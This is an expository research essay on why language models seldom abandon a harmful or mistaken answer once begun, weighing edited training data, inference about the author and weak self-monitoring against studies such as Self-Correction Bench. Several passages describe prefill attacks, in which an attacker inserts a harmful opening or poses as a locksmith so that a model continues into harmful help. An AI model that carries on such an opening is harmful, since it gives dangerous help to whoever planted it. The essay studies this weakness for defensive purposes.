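Pretraining pushes the probability that a model gives to a reversal towards the frequency of reversals in the text. Suppose a particular opening leads to a reversal in a share q of the training documents that contain it, and the model gives the reversal a probability p. The training procedure charges a penalty for each prediction, and the penalty is larger the less probable the model made the actual outcome. On average it comes to

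−q log p − (1 − q) log (1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. If only one writer in a hundred turns back, a model that gave reversal a probability of 50 per cent would lose more on the other 99 documents than it gained on that one.

An example with invented figures shows how deletion lowers q. Of 10,000 people who begin a harmful reply, 1,000 change their minds before they finish and 9,000 carry on. If all 1,000 leave the change visible, the training text contains 10,000 harmful openings, and 10 per cent of them lead to a reversal. If only 5 per cent of the 1,000 leave it visible, by adding something like "Actually, don't do this", and the other 950 delete what they wrote, the text contains 9,050 harmful openings and 50 reversals, so the share falls to 0.55 per cent.

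In general, if r is the share of authors who change their minds and k is the share of those who leave the change visible, then

q = rk / (1 − r + rk)

The top of the fraction counts the visible reversals. The bottom counts every opening that survives, whether its author carried on (1 − r) or visibly turned back (rk). The odds of a reversal are 1 to 9 when every change of mind stays visible, and 20 times longer, at 1 to 180, when only one in 20 does.

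The chance of a reversal at any given sentence is smaller still. If an answer has 20 sentences and a reversal is equally likely at each, 0.55 per cent over the whole answer is about 0.03 per cent per sentence, or one sentence in 3,600. If every reversal were visible, the rate would be about one sentence in 190.

| Authors who change their minds (r) | Changes left visible (k) | Surviving openings that lead to a reversal (q) |
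|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The second and fourth rows lead to nearly the same answer for different reasons. In one, many people change their minds and delete the evidence, while in the other hardly anyone changes their mind and nobody deletes anything. A model trained on either text would seldom turn back, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether editing is the cause.

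Nobody has measured r or k for harmful replies. Das and Kramer's figures for unsent Facebook posts suggest that people give up on much of what they start to write, but those figures cover posts of every kind. The formula also assumes that everybody who carries on publishes the result. If half of them kept the finished reply to themselves, q would double to about 1.1 per cent. So q depends on how much more often people delete a text after turning back partway than after finishing it.

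### Starting a correction and completing it

Many reversals begin with a correction marker, a word such as "wait" or "actually". We can therefore split the probability of such a reversal in two:

P(reversal) = P(marker) × P(correction | marker)

The second factor is the chance that a correction follows once the marker has appeared. Deletion affects the two factors very differently, because a writer who deletes a change of mind removes the marker and the correction together.

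Suppose that all 50 reversals among the 9,050 surviving replies begin with "actually", and that ten of the people who carried on used the word for something else, as in "Actually, it's easier in the morning." The chance of the marker is then 60 in 9,050, or 0.7 per cent, and the chance that a correction follows it is 50 in 60, or 83 per cent. Without deletion, the figures would have been 10 per cent and 99 per cent. Deletion has made the marker rare, but it is still a fairly reliable sign of a correction.

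A model trained on edited text could write a good retraction after "actually" and still almost never produce the word on its own. This would explain why researchers can get a model to correct its mistakes by adding "Wait" to its answer.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, uses a similar formula for models that receive faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,". A model may then say openly that something is wrong, or it may just carry on. The formula is

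accuracy = e × A₁ + (1 − e) × A₀

where e is the share of answers that openly acknowledge a mistake. A₁ is the accuracy when the added words are "Wait, I made a mistake", and A₀ is the share the model gets right without such an acknowledgement when nothing is added. The second term covers corrections that nobody announces, which the simpler product leaves out. Levelt's speakers made many of those, and a model might too.

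The formula also shows that the marker doesn't guarantee a reversal, since e can be well below 100 per cent even after "Wait,". After a harmful opening, the word could just as easily begin "Wait until she's asleep", which continues the harmful answer.

### Inferring the author from the opening

The word "wait" could be rare across the web and still common after a harmful opening, just as "amen" is rare in general but common at the end of a prayer. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an example from mathematics in *Inherited, Not Invented*, where they planted an arithmetic error in some partial solutions and left matching ones correct. One open model, Olmo 3 before post-training, wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47 per cent of the faulty passages and 20 per cent of the correct ones.

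This objection refutes a careless version of the argument but not the formula, because r and k describe what happens after one kind of opening, where their values could be higher or lower than after others. Novelists often have a character reconsider after a bad beginning, as Twain does with Huck's letter, whereas real people who regret a harmful reply will probably delete it.

The opening also tells the model something about the writer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that to predict a text, a model has to infer something about its author. After "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction has to match what someone who believes this would write, however few such people there are.

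Andreas tested the idea on a made-up encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten statements by a single author, and the text didn't state the author's type. He trained a small model on 10,000 articles and then had it write its own. About a third of the model's articles were consistent with the first type, about a third with the second, and the rest only with the third. He could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through a new article.

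A harmful opening is likewise evidence that the author is willing to help with harmful requests. Suppose again, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of people who answer such questions are careful and 10 per cent are willing to help with anything. Careful people begin a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time, and willing people do so 50 per cent of the time. Half of the careful people who begin one change their minds, and none of the willing people do.

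Even in unedited text, a harmful opening lowers the chance that the author is careful from 90 per cent to 15 per cent, and the chance of a reversal is then under 8 per cent. Each further harmful sentence would lower that chance again.

Deletion adds to the effect. If only 5 per cent of changes of mind stay visible, the chance of a reversal in these figures falls from just under 8 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The share of careful authors among those who leave a harmful opening in the text also falls, from 15 per cent to 9 per cent, because so many careful authors delete theirs.

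This inference is reasonable when a person wrote the opening, but not when the model produced it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the mistake with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's games isn't told this, so it chooses a box at random. Because the chosen box always had a prize in the records, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is still one half.

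The difference is in how the model updates its estimate of the hidden fact θ after an action a and an observation o:

- If somebody else acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- If the model acted: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second line leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence that the action would normally provide. For a harmful answer, θ is the kind of author and a is the opening. A model may have produced that opening through an unlucky choice of tokens, or an attacker may have inserted it. Either way, the opening is not evidence of whether the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play, is willing to help.

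Ordinary text generation nevertheless follows the first line. With the figures above, and before any deletion, the chance of a careful author is then 15 per cent, and under 8 per cent of harmful answers that have begun would reverse. Under the second line, the chance of a careful author would stay at 90 per cent, and 45 per cent of such answers would reverse.

Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a model to treat its own actions differently. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a practical reason to do this late. Learning the grammar of a language or the rules of a game takes a lot of data, but retraining on the right distribution afterwards can remove the false inference with little data.

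### Rare sequences and later training

Language models routinely produce sentences that don't appear in their training text, so perhaps they don't need many examples of people abandoning a harmful answer. They could combine what they have learned about corrections in cooking and mathematics with what they have learned about harm. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* gives this some support. The main models it tested had only been pretrained, largely on ordinary web text, yet they recovered from somebody else's faulty reasoning at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of model and test. They recovered from their own faulty reasoning at least once in 154 of 240.

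Recovering once is an easy test to pass, and the researchers had usually supplied the word "Wait,". The result is good evidence that models can complete a correction of a kind they have rarely seen, but weaker evidence about whether they will start one. Even a model that generalised perfectly would rarely begin a retraction if people rarely do, because a low probability would be the accurate prediction. Generalisation makes retractions more likely only if the model treats a harmful opening as similar to openings that people do take back.

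Developers can also add examples of reversal to the training data. In the invented example, adding 1,000 recovery examples to the 9,050 surviving replies would raise the share of reversals from 0.55 per cent to about 10 per cent. They don't need many, because the added examples only have to outweigh other texts that begin the same way, not the whole web.

Ordinary post-training doesn't supply examples of self-correction, however. *Self-Correction Bench* counted correction markers in collections of text that developers use at this stage. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections of reasoning written by models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. The paper's explanation is that people who write or judge model answers prefer polished, error-free ones, and that this preference carries over into AI-written examples. If so, a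 model learns from edited text in post-training as well as in pretraining.

The evidence on how much extra training a model needs to learn to correct itself is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* tested this on a model trained only on error-free solutions. Training it with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it, didn't work. Retraining the whole model did, but took as much compute as pretraining on corrections would have.

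*Self-Correction Bench* also used LoRA, to train a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, and had far more success. The model had been much worse at correcting errors in its own answers than the same errors in a user's message, and the training closed about three quarters of that gap. One possible reason is that Llama's earlier training data included some corrections from the web, whereas the earlier training data in the artificial experiment included none. If so, even the few reversals that survive editing may be important, because later training can build on them.

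Kou and colleagues measured how often many open models wrote "wait" when solving mathematical problems at different stages of training. After pretraining, Olmo 3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After midtraining, which included the thinking traces, the rate rose to 4.03, about a hundred times as high. This doesn't prove that the traces caused the increase, because other parts of the training mix changed too. But 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces also picked up the word, which their pretrained versions had hardly used.

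Reinforcement learning seldom had this effect by itself. In 17 of 18 cases, models that hardly wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning still hardly wrote it afterwards, although their accuracy typically rose by over 40 percentage points. The method rewards good answers among those the model already produces, so it has few reversals to reinforce if the model almost never reverses itself.

Reinforcement learning can also remove the habit of writing "wait". Kou and colleagues used 512 examples to teach a small model to write the word, then gave it 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Afterwards the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had nearly doubled. A model can get better at mathematics without writing "wait", and it may be correcting itself in other words or making fewer mistakes.

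Something similar could happen when developers train a model to refuse. If the model nearly always refuses from the first word during training, it will rarely start a harmful answer, so reinforcement learning will rarely reward it for abandoning one. This fits the suggestion in *Foundational Challenges* that post-training mainly changes how responses begin.

### Monitoring as a rival explanation

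The argument so far depends on a model learning to reverse from examples of other people reversing. Levelt's theory suggests that repair may instead depend on monitoring one's own speech. Speakers may learn phrases like "no, wait" from other people's repairs, but they can't use those repairs to detect their own mistakes. Someone who had learned English only from edited books would presumably still stop if they noticed that they had just recommended steel wool for a non-stick pan.

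On this view, a model fails to turn back from a harmful answer because it has no working monitor, and the amount of editing in its training text hardly matters. A monitor of the kind Levelt described would need an intention, a way to compare the output with it, and a way for that comparison to affect what comes next. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to the senses so that it can tell the body's own actions from outside events. Researchers think this may be why people can't tickle themselves.

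G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, argue that nothing in pretraining would lead a model to develop anything similar, because its predictions never affect the text that comes next. They looked for signs of it after post-training by asking a model 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The pretrained version chose a wide range of foods, while the post-trained version kept returning to a few, which suggests that post-trained models settle on a topic before producing the first word.

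They then made the answer begin with "Haggis is". An opening that someone else places in a model's answer is called a prefill. The post-trained model was less certain how to continue from this prefill than when the user had asked about haggis, while the pretrained model was more certain.

G. and Lindsey also had a Llama model answer a question and then report whether anyone had prefilled its answer, which it could often do correctly. To find out how, they replaced the model's stored representation of the user's request with one from a request about a specific topic, such as haggis. The model then reported a prefill even when it had written the whole answer itself. This happened with all eight topics they tried, and the opposite replacement made the model miss real prefills. The model was apparently comparing the answer with a record of the topic it was going to write about.

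*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude models. They tended to call a prefilled word an accident unless the experimenters had earlier inserted the same concept into their internal activity. The paper describes the models' awareness of their internal states as quite unreliable in most of its experiments.

These models seem to have two parts of a monitor, an intention and a way to compare it with the output. It is doubtful whether the comparison affects what they write next. In the Llama experiment, the replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the comparison seems to take place only when the model has to report on it. Neither paper shows a model making the comparison unprompted and abandoning its answer as a result.

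*Physics of Language Models* found the same gap in a model that had read only correct solutions. When the model began a wrong step, the researchers could detect the mistake from its internal state about 60 per cent of the time, but the model carried on anyway. It learned to correct such steps only after training on examples of correction. At least in this case, the model needed those examples to correct mistakes but not to register them internally, which partly supports each explanation.

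Even a perfect monitor might not stop a harmful answer. Levelt's speakers noticed when they said "left" instead of "pink" because they had meant to say "pink". But if a user tricks a model into helping, perhaps by pretending to be a locksmith, the harmful answer matches what the model planned to produce, so comparing the two would reveal no error. The model would have to check the answer against a standard of what it ought to say. Speech research offers little evidence about this kind of check because it rarely makes speakers stop.

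### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations lead to different predictions about experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Experiment | If deletion is the main cause | If inference about the author is the main cause | If weak monitoring is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain on unedited talk instead of finished prose | More reversals | Little change | Little change |
| Make the harmful opening longer | Depends on when people usually turn back | Fewer reversals | No fewer, since there is more to notice |
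| Use an opening the model was unlikely to write | No particular change | No particular change | More reversals |
| Add recovery examples without improving the monitor | More reversals | More reversals | Little change, or reversals in the wrong places |

The first experiment tests deletion most directly. But if people seldom abandon a harmful answer even when talking, unedited talk will contain few examples, and the model may not change much. That result would count against the whole safety claim, because it would mean that r was small and editors had little to remove.

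A model keeps no separate record of which tokens it chose, so if an attacker writes exactly what the model would have written, the model computes the same probabilities as if it had written the words itself. The third experiment therefore has to use openings the model is unlikely to write, because a monitor could distinguish only those from the model's own text. Researchers would also need to test the pretrained version, because G. and Lindsey found that a surprising word makes even that version's predictions less certain. More reversals after unlikely openings would be evidence of monitoring only if the increase was larger in the post-trained model than in the pretrained one.

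## Do models correct their own errors, and does training data explain when they do not?

Sums and logic puzzles are useful for studying why models fail to correct their errors, because the errors are easy to recognise. If a chatbot's answer begins "1 + 1 is 3", a reader can easily check whether the rest of the answer corrects it. If models fail because their training data contains too few corrections, adding more examples should help. But more examples should make little difference if the models don't detect their errors, unless the examples also train them to do so.

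### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, tests for errors that a model can correct in a user's message but not in its own reply. Tsui puts the same wrong answer in both places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds, "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui prefills the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In the published example, the model tells the user that 3 is incorrect, but it ends its own prefilled reply without correcting the error.

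Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of questions the model still answers correctly. A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or in its own reply, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recovered from 65.2 per cent of errors when they were in the user's message and 1.9 per cent when the same errors were in its own reply. Its blind spot on these problems was 1 − 1.9/65.2, or about 0.97.

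The benchmark includes 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, and 1,313 school maths problems with mistakes that a language model inserted into the solutions. Another 448 harder problems come with solutions containing mistakes that language models made themselves. Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning, and their average blind spot was 64.5 per cent.

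| Average accuracy | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the top row, since these models can correctly answer which letter comes after A. Two of Anthropic's models also had blind spots of 52.5 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4). On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected the user's error almost every time but recovered from an error in its own reply only 43 per cent of the time.

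Tsui planted errors that the models might never have made, so these figures don't show that models miss two thirds of their errors in everyday use. Tsui also took real mistakes that several small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, so they could have caught at least that share the first time. The rest may have been too hard for them, in which case learning to say "wait" would help little.

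The two versions also differ in ways other than whose words contain the error. A user who volunteers an answer seems to be asking for a check, and the model starts a new turn to give one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the label on the text from the effect of its position in the conversation.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) examines why generating a token would suppress a model's ability to detect the error in it. However, the model did not generate the error in either version of Tsui's main experiment, so the blind spot there must come from how the model treats text in its own turn, regardless of who wrote it.

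### Moving the error to another speaker

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried more labels. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other trials they repeated the claim in a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the model's stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model named the claim and rejected it.

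The experiment covered twelve combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, the most effective label raised the correction rate significantly, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the claim 53 per cent of the time when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and 93 per cent of the time when a user repeated it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 40 and 90 per cent.

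Some of this gain may come from repetition, because the model reads the claim twice when a user or a calculator repeats it. In another test with one model, putting the claim in plain brackets or tags helped, and labeling its source helped more.

Chen and colleagues also found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Levelt's speakers similarly replaced some wrong words without saying "no" or "sorry", but a listener could still hear the replacement. The models left the false claim in their reasoning without retracting it. A count of visible corrections therefore misses some recoveries, and changing the label did more to expose errors than to improve final answers.

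Tsui looked for the effect of the label inside two models. He recorded their internal activity at the last token of an error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's own reply, and calculated the average difference. He then subtracted this difference while each model processed an error in its own reply, which made the activity more like its response to a user's error. The Llama model's accuracy on school maths rose from 2 to 26 per cent. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

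So these models have at least some of the skill they need, and the label affects whether they use it. That counts against a simple lack of ability, but it doesn't show where the habit came from. A model could learn this habit from training conversations in which the assistant corrects users but never itself.

### Corrections in post-training data

Tsui attributes models' failure to correct their own errors to a shortage of correction markers in ordinary post-training data. The typical example contains none of his seven markers, which include "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on", and even an example at the 95th percentile of its collection had only one. Two collections of reasoning text had medians of 30 and 170, but they may not be typical of such text, since a third, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero.

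The contrast is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because they are counts per example and reasoning traces can be very long. "But" and "However" also begin many sentences that correct nothing. Tsui counted only post-training data, so his figures can't show whether people's deletions have made corrections rare in pretraining text. The closest evidence is still Gandhi and colleagues' finding that backtracking is infrequent in mathematical web pages.

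Tsui's fine-tuning experiment is better evidence than the counts. Fine-tuning cut the Llama model's average blind spot by 76.0 per cent. On school maths, the model's accuracy when its own reply contained an error rose from 2 to 36 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the 5,306 reasoning traces used for fine-tuning came from non-mathematical collections, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting rather than the maths it needed.

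Part of the fall in the blind spot occurred because the model also became worse at correcting users' errors in school maths. Its accuracy there fell from 65 to 56 per cent, which shrinks the blind spot without any improvement in self-correction. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot on school maths would have fallen from 97 to 44 per cent rather than to 35, which would still be a large improvement.

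Training on many more traces reduced blind spots only slightly further. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained two Llama models on about 600,000 traces, and their blind spots were on average 84.1 per cent smaller than those of the models Tsui compared them with. If a few thousand examples can produce most of the effect, the models were probably learning when to use a skill they already had.

Users of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can have the models write out their reasoning or answer directly. When its reply already contained an error, the 14-billion-parameter version reached the right answer 84 per cent of the time in reasoning mode and 12 per cent in direct mode, though both modes use the same network with the same training.

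A shortage of corrections in direct answers can explain that difference if Qwen3 learned that reasoning contains reversals and direct answers don't, but a shortage across the training data as a whole can't. Reasoning mode may also give the model more chances to notice an error, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the model fails to notice its errors when it answers directly.

### What "Wait" does

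The easiest remedy, adding "Wait" after the error, needs no training. In Tsui's tests, it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. It raised the same Qwen3 model's accuracy in direct mode from 12 to 87 per cent, slightly above its accuracy in reasoning mode. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

We would expect this if editing had made correction markers rare without making them less reliable. Tsui found that "Wait" hardly moved the models' internal activity in the direction associated with a user's error. He suggests that it probably works instead through links between markers and corrections that the models learned in pretraining.

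But "Wait" also gives the model information, because people usually say it when they have noticed a problem. Adding it implies that a check has failed, even if the model never ran one, so it would also help a model without a monitor.

If somebody casts doubt on correct work, a model that can check for itself should find nothing wrong and carry on. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Daniel Theron ran a test like this on four open models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters. The models made 15,200 attempts at maths problems, and after each step they had to state how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions to problems that the models sometimes got right.

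At that step, the models' stated confidence averaged between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Llama's confidence in the solution so far dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7 per cent of its first errors, compared with 4.1 per cent of matching correct steps. The other three models' confidence almost never dropped that much. About 11 per cent of the flawed solutions still ended with the right answer, so the models sometimes recovered without help.

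Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the incorrect step with 10 or 95 per cent and had the model continue. The low number raised the rate at which models corrected themselves by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Putting the low number after a correct step reduced the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. The models often responded to the low number without establishing whether the step was wrong.

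This is the best evidence here for a monitoring problem, because the models could respond to a warning but rarely produced one. However, a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to what it represents internally. *Physics of Language Models* reports that many mistakes could be detected from a model's internal state even though its output showed no sign of them.

Editing might contribute to the overconfidence. Someone who writes a sum and doubts it will usually check and fix it before anyone else reads it. Few people publish a step with a note saying they are 10 per cent sure of it. A model trained on finished solutions could learn that a step on the page is nearly always right. We can't tell from Theron's experiment whether this happened, because it compared models without changing their training data.

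### What pretraining alone can teach

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found that pretrained models could correct errors, so post-training data cannot be the only source of this ability. It tested 40 snapshots of OLMo 2 models, saved at different points in pretraining, on six sets of problems covering maths, code, logic and general knowledge.

The snapshots often recovered from planted errors and less often from their own, and both kinds of recovery became more common as training went on. Accuracy on the planted errors rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. One 7-billion-parameter model continued a puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after training on only about 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of its eventual training text.

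The researchers usually supplied the word "Wait," but left it out in one test. Later snapshots still recovered more often than earlier ones, but tended not to mention the mistake. The researchers counted every right answer after faulty reasoning as reflection. Some of these models may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem afresh, which would be useful but isn't the same as noticing an error and withdrawing it.

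Models had more trouble correcting their own errors, partly because the researchers kept only questions that every snapshot of a given size had answered wrongly. As pretraining continued, the models became more likely to say that something was wrong with their reasoning, but their accuracy improved less consistently, and on the general knowledge questions it hardly rose. These statements are also weak evidence that the models noticed their errors, since the researchers had already written "Wait,".

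The study weakens the claim that training on edited text leaves a model unable to correct itself. But Kou and colleagues' counts of "wait" suggest that a pretrained model may rarely correct itself explicitly unless prompted.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) may help explain why a model can have a skill without using it. The researchers took a pretrained model's internal activity from shortly before the point where a reasoning text backtracks, and used only this activity to calculate a pattern associated with backtracking. Adding the pattern to the activity of a version trained to reason made that version backtrack, but adding it to the pretrained model did not.

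Pretraining had apparently produced a signal that later training connected to backtracking. If the signal means something like "this may be wrong", the pretrained model can partly detect possible errors but has not learned to act on them, which favours missing training data as the explanation for uncorrected errors. The signal's meaning is uncertain, though, because it appeared in many contexts, and the researchers doubt that it alone controls backtracking.

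### Putting mistakes into pretraining text

The most direct way to test the data explanation is to change a model's training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Tian Ye and three colleagues did this with artificial school maths problems. Each step of a solution calculates one quantity from others, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating everything it depends on. Ye's team inserted such false starts into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step. In the most extreme version, each step had a 50% chance of beginning with a false start.

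On some of the hardest problems, a model trained only on error-free solutions got 78 per cent right. Models trained on the same amount of text, but with false starts included, did better, getting up to 95 per cent right, even though their training text covered fewer problems because each solution was longer.

Ye and colleagues also gave the model trained on error-free data an artificial monitor, which checked its internal state for mistakes after each sentence. If the monitor found one, the model deleted the sentence and tried again. On the same hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78 to about 80 per cent. A perfect monitor with up to 50 retries raised it to about 87 per cent. Averaged over all the tests, many of them much easier, the model with the perfect monitor reached about 97 per cent, compared with 98 for the best training on false starts.

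These results support the view that models fail to correct their errors because their training data contains too few corrections. Training on corrections helped the model more than using a nearly perfect error detector and randomly sampling another attempt when it flagged a mistake. The comparison is slightly unfair to error detection, though, because the realistic detector was 99 per cent accurate overall but its underlying method missed many of the steps where the model had gone wrong.

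Training on so many mistakes did not lead the models to make many themselves. When a fifth of the training steps could begin with a false start, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct beginning was still more likely at each step, so the model usually produced one. Copying a later step of a correct solution to an earlier point was an easy way to create false starts for training, and it worked nearly as well as inserting real mistakes.

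### Why planted mistakes may not be enough

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had much less success with a similar idea, taken partly from self-driving cars, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. A program that had learned only from good driving gradually drifted onto the edge of its lane, and engineers fixed this by training it to steer back from artificial displacements. The drift was a case of exposure bias, so planted mistakes might be expected to help a language model in the same way.

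The team trained three small models, with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained between one and four planted mistakes. Each mistake was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training taught the models to predict that sentence and the correct step, but not the mistake.

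Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave each model a partial solution that ended in an error and checked whether it announced a mistake. Some errors came from the program that had planted mistakes in the training data, and others were natural mistakes made by the same kind of model after training on clean solutions.

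| Model and task | Planted mistakes recognised | Natural mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted mistakes were not obviously different from the natural ones. The team took 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each model and ran the program that planted mistakes 10,000 times per solution, to see whether it would produce exactly the same first wrong step. It did so at least once for more than 95 per cent of the solutions. Even so, the models had learned to recognise the program's mistakes much better than their own.

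A likely reason is that a random planted mistake usually replaces a step the model would have got right, so the model can detect the mistake by comparing it with the step it would have written. This comparison doesn't help with a natural mistake, because that is the step the model would have written. Wu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but it fits the results of Qwen's attempts to repair natural mistakes in multiplication. It corrected only 40 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of the planted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it wrote the same wrong step again.

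The experiment points more to a lack of monitoring than to a simple shortage of examples, since the models had read plenty of corrections and learned to produce them when cued. The team also thinks that examples need to match the mistakes a particular model makes in a particular context, or give it much more help in finding a different approach. Reinforcement learning can provide matching mistakes because the model practises on its own attempts.

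Several differences could explain why Ye's team succeeded. In their problems, the model can detect a false start by checking whether the necessary quantities have already appeared. They also kept the arithmetic simple, whereas checking a step in long multiplication is about as hard as doing it. Wu's team suspected this and added Sudoku because its moves are easy to check. The models still failed to recognise most natural mistakes there, so ease of checking can't be the full explanation.

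The repairs also differ, because after a false start Ye's model only has to choose another quantity to work on, whereas Wu's model has to redo a sum it has just got wrong. Ye's models learned to correct themselves as they learned to solve problems, from the start of training, but Wu's team added correction to models that already had settled ways of working. Ye's team also had trouble adding correction late. Corrections helped their model trained on error-free data only after extensive retraining of the entire network.

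The studies also measured success differently. Ye's team mainly compared final answers, so a model could score higher by avoiding false starts as well as by correcting them. Wu's team checked the very next step for an admission of error. Testing Ye's models on both planted and natural mistakes would show whether they have the same weakness.

This also makes the 76 per cent reduction in *Self-Correction Bench* harder to interpret, because Tsui measured it with planted errors. His training traces came from models that reason at length, and many of the mistakes in them were presumably natural, which may make them better to train on than random errors. But those mistakes came from other models, and the fine-tuned Llama might be worse at correcting its own.

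*First Try Matters* (2025) varied the amount of second-guessing in reasoning traces by cutting each trace to between one and six reflections. Every model trained on the same number of tokens. Models trained on traces with more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer answers. Longer answers give a model more room to reason, so the accuracy gain doesn't show that the models caught more mistakes.

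### Instructing a model to repair an opening

Developers can also ask for self-repair directly. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for smartwatches and similar devices. A tiny model on the device immediately writes the first few words of an answer, and a much larger model on a remote server continues it. The user has already seen the opening when the large model takes over, so it can't erase a bad start, just as a speaker on the telephone can't take back words the listener has heard.

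The researchers did not expect the large model to recover well from a poor opening by default, and wrote instructions for three ways of doing so. These were to begin a new line with "Correction:", to turn the error into a joke, and to write a "HUMAN SELF-REPAIR pivot", a natural bridging sentence of at most twelve words, followed by the right answer.

In one example, a user asks about TFLite Micro, software for running AI on very small devices. The tiny model begins, "TFLite Micro is a company that specializes in". The large model continues with "Wait, that's not right" and a correct description of the software. The reversal comes mid-sentence, and the trouble source and the editing term are both visible.

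The large model corrected 3.7 per cent of four-word openings, 8.4 per cent of eight-word openings and 16.4 per cent of sixteen-word openings. The rate rose because a longer opening gives the tiny model more opportunity to go wrong. In one sixteen-word opening, the tiny model gave Seattle a population of 37 million. These rates don't measure how many poor openings the large model failed to correct.

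Fifteen volunteers ranked the three kinds of recovery, placing the natural one first and the line beginning "Correction:" last. This result is compatible with Tsui's view that people who judge model answers favour error-free ones, because every answer in the comparison contained an error. It suggests that users may not mind a visible repair that sounds like one a person would make.

As evidence about causes, the system is most like the experiments with "Wait". An instruction warns the large model that the opening may be poor and describes how to recover. With this help, the model can produce a human-style repair without new training, so it must already have learned what one looks like. Cheng and colleagues didn't test how often it would make such repairs without the instruction.

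### Models trained to reason

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Tsui tested so few closed models because researchers usually lack the access needed to plant an error in their replies. Researchers can still learn something from open models trained to reason, since the leading companies now train their models in a similar way.

On Tsui's benchmark, such models had a small blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own replies than errors from the user. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 77 per cent of the false claims in its own reasoning, and changing the label made no significant difference. Training can therefore remove much of the failure to correct checkable errors, which means the failure is not a fixed property of programs that write one token at a time.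 These results don't show whether the models became better at noticing errors or just more likely to look for them.

Another way to avoid the problem is to have a model check its work in a new conversation, where it reads the text as somebody else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this method and hypothesizes that it removes the trigger for the blind spot, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. The review happens after the first answer is complete, so it is closer to an author reading proofs than to a speaker who stops halfway.

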